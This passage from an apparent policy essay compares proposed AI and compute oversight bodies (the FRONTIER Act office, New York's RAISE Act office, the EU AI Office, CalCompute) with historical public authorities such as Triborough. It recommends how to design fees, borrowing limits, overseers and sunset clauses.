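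Khanna's comparison to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission suggests that a new commission would charge the industry it oversees but need Congress to set its budget, as the nuclear regulator does. Such a commission would not have revenue independence, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* its members probably could not have removal protection either. It would still have one advantage over a single Under Secretary, because members who disagreed with a decision could publish their reasons.

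Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

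*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". His suspicion is reasonable, because an established company can often afford rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an odd request if the company only wanted to hold back rivals. Much would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators. Evaluators who work inside a company every day can see records that it would never give the government, but they may also come to share its view of what is safe.

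### New York and Brussels

State laws have been more modest than many of their supporters wanted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

New York's RAISE Act gives oversight of frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Developers must report safety incidents to the office, and large ones must also register and pay its costs. These payments should make its funding steadier than that of the Authorities Budget Office, but the legislature must still approve its spending because New York's constitution requires an appropriation before the state can spend money. The governor chooses the department's head with the state Senate's consent, so the office has little protection from a hostile governor. The FRONTIER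 Act could also take away much of the office's work.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints the office's staff. The office is funded from the EU budget. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review those fines, and its Court of Auditors checks the Commission's spending.

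The AI Office also promotes European AI research and business, so it has the same conflict of aims as the June draft. The danger may be smaller than at the Atomic Energy Commission, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which European officials have less reason to protect. The danger would grow if a European developer caught up.

### Public compute

California and New York have begun to provide compute as a public service. Something like a traditional public authority is most likely to appear there, because a data centre can charge its users much as a toll bridge charges drivers.

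California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and other public-interest uses. The group must estimate the cluster's cost and recommend how to fund and govern it, but this work depends on an appropriation. If the University of California hosts the cluster, the university may accept private donations for it. The law does not authorise bonds, though the group may suggest them.

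New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions that share a computing centre in Buffalo, is further along. It started with more than $400 million from the state, its members and private donors. At the federal level, the June draft would also establish in law a National AI Research Resource, which would buy computing time and data for researchers, public agencies and small companies.

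None of these three plans depends on revenue bonds. Grants run out, so if Empire AI wants new chips in five years, it will have to ask the state or its donors for more money, and they can attach conditions. An authority that sold computing time to companies could borrow against that income instead, though less easily than Triborough did, because a bridge can earn tolls for a century while AI chips become outdated within a few years. Lenders would want their money back quickly, which would limit how long the authority could stay in debt without winning new customers.

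A different kind of body would inspect compute that others own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries would register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. An international technical body would help verify that they complied.

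Such a body would hold extremely sensitive information about where each country kept its chips. It would be hard to reform. Two states often could not agree on changes to the Port Authority, and changing a treaty would need agreement among many rival governments. But each member could threaten to leave, which would give it more influence than either state alone had over the Port Authority.

### How the designs compare

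The table covers the bodies whose funding and control are clearest. "Silent" means the text has no rule on the point, so general law would apply.

| Body | Who pays | Who can cut the money | Who appoints and removes | What information it holds | Who can inspect it | When its powers expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act office | Developers pay for registration; silent on the rest | Silent, so Congress through appropriations | Commerce Secretary appoints; silent on removal | Audits, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Attorney General can read full audits; Congress gets reports; public gets redacted audits | Silent for the office; 45 or 90 days for emergency orders |
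| Licensed auditors under the same bill | Presumably the developer | Silent, so presumably the developer | Developer chooses; Under Secretary can revoke the licence | Developers' unredacted records | Under Secretary and Attorney General | Silent |
| CAISI in the June draft | Congress, developers and auditors | Congress, but stopping the fees would take a new law | Commerce Secretary appoints; silent on removal | Test results, audits and incident reports | Two committees get a yearly report; company records exempt from public requests | After three years |
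| Federal testing framework | Agencies, from their own budgets | Congress | The president, through agency heads | Models before release and classified test results | Details not public | When a president revokes the order |
| New York's RAISE Act office | Large developers | State legislature | Governor chooses the department's head | Registrations and incident reports | State comptroller and legislature | Silent |
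| EU AI Office | EU budget | European Parliament and member governments | European Commission | Developers' documents and test results | Court of Auditors; EU courts review fines | Silent |
| CalCompute planning group | State appropriation | State legislature | State officials and legislative leaders | Cost and planning studies | Legislature gets its report | When it delivers its report |

The bodies in the table lack the features that most entrenched Triborough. None can issue revenue bonds or make covenants with lenders, and none has a leader protected from removal the way Moses was. A later legislature could change or abolish any of them without first paying off investors.

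The FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws loosely resembles New York's promise to protect Triborough from competing crossings. But Congress could lift the ban by an ordinary vote, because no investors would hold a contract that depended on it.

Only the June draft clearly provides for independent revenue, and its sunset clause would limit the effect. New York's office charges developers but still needs an appropriation, and the FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only a small part of its office's work. The federal proposals are therefore more likely to create an underfunded office than one with enough money to escape control.

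Several designs more closely resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. The June draft and the EU AI Office combine promoting AI with overseeing it. The federal testing framework relies on classified results, and officials have refused to explain how it works. Both House bills would exempt companies' safety records from public records requests, though the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish redacted audits and would let state attorneys general receive reports.

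## Which design features an AI or compute authority should avoid

Most of the AI bodies in current proposals would be short of money, but that could change quickly. Companies spend so much on chips and data centres that even a tiny charge on compute would raise more than most regulators need.

### An invented compute agency

Suppose a legislature creates an agency to license large clusters of AI chips. To spare taxpayers, the law lets the agency keep a fee of 0.1 per cent of licence holders' annual spending on compute. They spend $600 billion a year, so the agency receives $600 million. It needs $200 million for inspectors, tests and offices. The table shows what happens if compute spending grows by 40 per cent a year while the agency's costs stay the same.

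| Year | Compute spending | Fee income | Surplus | Debt the surplus would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 billion | $600 million | $400 million | $5.3 billion |
| 2 | $840 billion | $840 million | $640 million | $8.4 billion |
| 3 | $1,176 billion | $1.18 billion | $976 million | $12.9 billion |
| 4 | $1,646 billion | $1.65 billion | $1.45 billion | $19.1 billion |

The last column uses the same terms as the earlier toll example, with coverage of 1.5, 4 per cent interest and repayment over 40 years. In the first year the agency could promise lenders $267 million a year, the $400 million surplus divided by 1.5. Lenders might well refuse to lend to a new agency in a young industry for 40 years, but even over ten years it could borrow about $2.2 billion, or 11 years of running costs. The legislators never decided to give the agency this much; it resulted from picking a rate that looked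 small before the industry grew.

The fee also gives the agency a financial reason to license more compute. If it refuses to license a cluster that would cost its owner $30 billion a year, it gives up $30 million a year in fees, enough to pay 150 inspectors $200,000 each.

Borrowing would make this worse. Suppose the agency borrows the full $5.3 billion in its first year, then finds a danger serious enough to justify halting the largest training runs. If the halt cuts compute spending by a quarter, fee income falls to $450 million. After paying its running costs, the agency has $250 million left, about $17 million less than it owes its lenders that year. It would then have a strong financial reason to decide that the danger was less serious.

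### Fees that don't reward approval

Honest officials can respond to an incentive like this without realizing it. The best evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which Congress made almost entirely dependent on fees in 1991. Its examination fees covered less than a third of the cost of examining applications, so it relied on fees that inventors paid only after receiving a patent.

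*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) compared the office's decisions before and after the change. The office became more inclined to grant the patents that earned it the most money. These were patents in fields where owners usually pay to renew them, and patents for large companies, which pay full fees while small ones pay half. The bias was stronger when the office seemed short of money.

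The invented fee works in much the same way, because the agency earns nothing from a cluster it refuses to license. Wasserman told senators that she knew of no other federal agency whose main decisions had such a large effect on its budget, and that the FDA gets no extra fee for approving a drug. The patent evidence is therefore a warning about charging for approvals, and much less about user fees in general.

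The Hamilton Project (2023) summarises Wasserman and Frakes's proposed remedy, which was to charge more for examining a patent application and nothing for issuing the patent. A compute agency could likewise charge for each inspection, whether or not it grants the licence. This would be hard on a small company that pays in full and is refused. A discount for small applicants would do little harm, because the agency would still collect the same amount from each of them whatever it decided.

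If the legislature still prefers a charge on compute spending, it should approve the agency's budget first and then set the rate to raise that amount. Raising $200 million a year would require a rate of about 0.033 per cent in the first year and 0.012 per cent in the fourth. Any surplus should reduce the next year's fees. Sending it to the Treasury would also keep the money from the agency, but would give the legislature a small financial incentive to favour more compute spending.

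Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want a similar arrangement for the private organisations that evaluate AI systems. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a public body would approve the fund's budget and fees. They borrow the idea from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies and collects fees from those companies under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

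The agency's work may outgrow a fixed budget. If inspection costs rose in line with compute spending, the agency would need about $549 million by the fourth year, and a $200 million cap would leave most of the new clusters unchecked. The approved budget should therefore rise with a measure of workload that the agency doesn't control, such as the number of large sites.

Governments may want a much higher charge for other reasons. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss taxes to discourage harmful uses of AI or to make up for payroll taxes lost when companies replace workers. A 1 per cent tax on the invented industry would raise $6 billion, 30 times what the agency needs. A government that wants such a tax should collect it as ordinary revenue and fund the agency separately.

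### When a few companies pay most of the bill

An agency can still depend on its largest payers even if its fees are capped. If five developers accounted for 80 per cent of compute spending, they would pay an average of $32 million each, or 16 per cent of the $200 million budget.

According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by Senate investigators, the savings bank Washington Mutual paid its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, at least $30 million a year before the bank collapsed in 2008. That was 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. The investigators found that the office saw the bank as a "constituent" and repeatedly ignored its own examiners' findings, as reported in American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. The fees were probably only part of the reason, since regulators can grow close to an industry without being paid by it.

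Companies have even more influence if they can choose their regulator. American banks can switch between national and state charters, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency collects fees only from national banks. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, argues that the office has undercut stricter state rules to attract banks and their fees. A compute agency should have no competing regulator, and the law should set each company's share of the fees by formula so that nobody can bargain over it.

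### No borrowing and no binding promises

The agency's law should forbid it to borrow or to pledge its future fees. The one real drawback is that the agency couldn't pay for expensive machines over the years it used them. A testing cluster, for example, might cost $400 million, which is two years of the agency's budget. The agency would have to ask the legislature for a separate appropriation. That would be slow, but legislators ought to vote on a purchase of that size anyway.

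Even without bondholders, the agency could make expensive promises to developers. Each licence should therefore state that the rules may change and that the holder will get no compensation if they do.

Developers would dislike this. A company about to spend $20 billion on a data centre will want assurance that the rules won't change a year later, and without it the company may build less or build elsewhere. The agency could offer a year's notice of any change that isn't urgent. This would give investors some security, and a later legislature would lose very little by waiting.

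### Narrow purposes and an end date

Triborough could build almost any road that might bring traffic to a bridge. A compute agency with the power to do anything that "promotes the safe growth of compute" could justify paying for power stations or chip factories. The law creating the agency should instead list its tasks, such as licensing, inspecting and testing, and require a vote before adding any others.

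But the list shouldn't fix technical details that will soon be out of date. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI agency must be able to restructure its certification process as the technology advances. The agency should therefore be able to raise or lower its own thresholds, as long as it keeps to its listed tasks. The law has to grant this power expressly. The AI Now Institute explains that, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

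The agency should also have an end date that doesn't depend on its debts, unlike Triborough's. The right length is hard to choose, but seven years seems more sensible than three. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* warns that setting up a new agency could take years, so a three-year limit might close the agency soon after it hired its first good inspectors.

Under a sunset clause, oversight could also lapse because the legislature is deadlocked, so the existing safety rules should stay in force for a year after the end date. The agency may also try to please the industry as renewal approaches. The FDA faces this pressure when its drug fees come up for renewal, and AI Now points out that the agency even reports back to the companies on how it used the money.

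### Separate owners and regulators of compute

If the invented agency spent its $5.3 billion on a data centre and rented out the chips, it would be licensing its own competitors. It could gain customers by rejecting a rival cluster on safety grounds. A separate public body should own any public compute, and the regulator should inspect that body as it would any other operator.

Separating the regulator from the public owner of compute would make the two bodies compete for the same few engineers. It would also leave the regulator without its own chips, even though testing AI models takes a lot of compute. AI Now notes that the main American suppliers of compute, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products that a regulator would have to oversee. Instead of renting from them, the regulator could rent from the public owner at a price set in advance.

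### Two overseers who can read the files

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had full access but little interest in finding problems. A second overseer helps only if the agency can't shut it out. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, wanted tougher action on Washington Mutual, but the bank's main regulator resisted, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Each overseer therefore needs its own legal right to the agency's files.

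Banking also provides unusually good evidence that one overseer may miss what another would catch. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither can choose which banks it sees. Seru, in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, reports that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did under identical rules. *Inconsistent Regulators*, which presents the same research, adds that banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors. The second finding is weaker because those states may have differed in other ways.

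The compute agency's two overseers could be a legislative committee and an audit office that committee chairs don't control. Party loyalty is a good reason not to rely on committees alone. Moynihan's *Democrats need a theory of power* counts two Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings with administration witnesses in the first year of President Trump's second term, compared with 24 in President Biden's first year.

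Both overseers would need security clearances and technical staff. Hiring thirty specialists for each, at $300,000 a person, would cost $18 million a year, or 9 per cent of the agency's budget. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent technical advice until Congress defunded it in 1995.

Letting more people read an agency's files increases the risk of leaks and the number of requests the agency must answer. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, propose useful limits for a new office that would oversee the government's own computer systems. Its staff could read most files but not change or remove them, a permanent log would record everything they did, and they could not block another agency's decisions. Agencies can more easily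 ignore an overseer that has no veto, but such an overseer can't take over their work.

### The danger of starving the agency

An agency with all these restraints could still fail by being too weak. Congress allowed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Faivre and Cen. The hypothetical agency needs 20 times that amount.

A shortage of money can make a regulator lenient as well as slow. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *The Failed Promise of User Fees*, found that when the patent office's costs exceeded its fee income, it treated some applications more favourably to restore its finances. Companies also behave differently when they are monitored less. Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, found that banks manipulated their reported earnings more after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its monitoring of them. Their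 market value also fell by 7 per cent relative to their book value, so even shareholders seem to have lost from weaker supervision.

Multi-year funding would help. The legislature could approve $600 million for three years and have the Treasury pay it out every quarter without waiting for a request. The consumer bureau's director was able to cut off its money by not requesting any. The agency could keep a reserve of up to $100 million, enough for six months. Legislators could object through the budget only once every three years instead of every year, but they could still change the law, and their auditors could still examine the agency's accounts.

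*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest marks for independence to bodies with strong statutory guarantees and broad legal powers. It also rewards dedicated funding and in-house expertise. These criteria are reasonable, but Triborough had a protected board, toll income and permanent engineers, and would have scored well on most of them. A scorecard like this also needs to cover who can inspect the body and who can change the law that governs it.

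### Political orders and protected findings

A well-funded agency can still become a tool for rewarding friends and punishing critics. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the Trump administration prefers to regulate through broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rules. After the government made Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system "arbitrary" and raised the suspicion that a long feud with the company mattered more than safety. Without published criteria, that suspicion is hard to test, and even a justified order looks political.

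After *Trump v. Slaughter*, US law can no longer dependably protect the agency's director from dismissal. Protecting the agency's technical findings is more promising. If its scientists concluded that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the director could still license the model, but would have to give written reasons, and the unedited finding would go to both overseers on the same day. A rule like this would have prevented Milton Shaw from censoring his laboratories' reports.

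A separate testing body could go further. The Supreme Court left some room for protecting officials who only investigate and inform, so the law might protect testers from dismissal while leaving the licensing decision to someone the president can dismiss. But a mistaken finding would spread as fast as a correct one, and scientists might write more cautiously if they knew every draft conclusion could become a political fight. The rule should cover signed findings but not early drafts.

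Scientists also need a way to seek a remedy if the agency breaks the rule. Asterisk praises the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would let workers take a retaliation complaint to federal court if the Department of Labor hadn't decided it within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush a decision just before the deadline, but it could not delay the case indefinitely.

Asterisk argues more broadly that AI laws should work even when the president is hostile to them, so authority should be spread among Congress, the courts and the states. It admits this could also slow a president with good policies. Marc Dunkelman, who has worked in Democratic administrations, makes that objection more strongly. According to Moynihan, he argues that progressives were so alarmed by men like Moses that they put too many checks on government. Moynihan agrees that there is too much procedure but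 denies that concentrating power is the cure. The compute agency can avoid much of this conflict if its overseers review decisions afterwards instead of approving each one first.

### Depending on developers for expertise

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Companies can use that advantage to shape what a regulator sees. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers giving evaluators limited access to models and very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

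A legal right of access would be a better basis for evaluations than an invitation from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues add a rule that an evaluator may report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding its records.

Hiring is harder to fix. Cohen and colleagues would make senior officials wait two years after leaving before they could work for companies their agency regulated, and would end the practice of borrowing unpaid staff from private employers. AI Now warns that closing this "revolving door" can keep talented people out of government, especially in fast-moving technical fields. A two-year ban would cost an engineer a great deal if AI companies paid several times a government salary. The agency would probably have to pay much more than the normal federal scale, or accept a shorter ban for junior staff.

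Charitable money can fill some funding gaps, but it isn't neutral either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends that foundations fund international monitoring for AI systems that escape human control, because foundation money can be independent of developers. It also warns that institutions' priorities tend to follow those of their funders, including foundations with close ties to governments.

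### Which secrets to keep

Some information about AI needs strong protection, above all a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. The prompts testers use to get a model to output dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon, need similar protection.

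There is good reason to keep weights on the developer's own machines and let inspectors test the model there, but that doesn't justify hiding the result. The public can learn that a model failed a test for biological weapons without learning which questions it answered.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that too little protection for trade secrets would make companies reluctant to give access, while too much would let them suppress findings. A workable rule would require a written reason for each secret, let both overseers read the material, and require its release after a fixed period unless the agency renews the reason.

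### Where the comparison with authorities fails

Regulators seldom own anything that earns tolls, so they can't repeat Triborough's cycle of borrowing and building. An AI regulator could do so only if a legislature gave it an unusually generous fee or let it own compute.

Triborough also collected small tolls from millions of drivers, few of whom had much power to resist, whereas a compute agency would collect large sums from a handful of companies that can lobby, sue or move. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres may push computing to other states or countries. The agency is therefore more likely to give in to the companies that fund it than to ignore everyone else.

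AI also changes much faster than bridges. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. A yearly report to the legislature would cover about six new models per developer, most of them already in use. Reviews after the fact suit a bridge authority well but may come too late for a dangerous model, so an AI agency needs emergency powers that no bridge authority had.

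*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns policymakers against an "analogy trap", treating AI as if it were an older technology, and argues that some AI systems now hold power in their own right. The warning applies less to lessons about budgets and boards, because the people who run an AI agency will need money and allies much as Moses did. But it does point to a new risk, because an agency that used a developer's model to analyse that developer's safety records would depend on the company in a way that no bridge authority depended on its drivers.

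### How strong the evidence is

The ranking below takes into account both how clearly the evidence shows a problem and how likely an AI regulator is to have it.

| Rank | Recommendation | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two overseers with their own access and technical staff | Nuclear safety files; banks that alternate between supervisors | Both overseers may be friendly to the agency |
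| 2 | Fees that match an approved budget and don't depend on approvals | Patent decisions before and after 1991 | Few agencies charge for approvals |
| 3 | Separate bodies for owning and regulating compute | The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs | It promoted reactors more than it owned them |
| 4 | Multi-year funding and protected findings | The consumer bureau; the patent office when short of money | Nobody has tried the whole design |
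| 5 | No promises that bind later legislatures | Court rulings on the Port Authority and savings banks | A regulator without investors makes few such promises |
| 6 | No borrowing, and surplus returned | Triborough's refunding | Regulators seldom borrow |
| 7 | Narrow purposes | Triborough's road and park powers | Elected officials approved much of what it built |
| 8 | A sunset clause | Triborough's missed closing date | Legislators chose to extend its life |

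The recommendation on overseers ranks first because the same failure appeared in agencies funded by tolls, appropriations and fees, so the source of the money can't explain it. The ban on borrowing ranks low because legislators may never need it, but they should still include it, since it takes one sentence and burdens a regulator very little. The sunset clause has weaker evidence and carries more risk, since it could end oversight at a bad moment. If legislators have to give up one of these protections to pass a law, they should give up the sunset clause.
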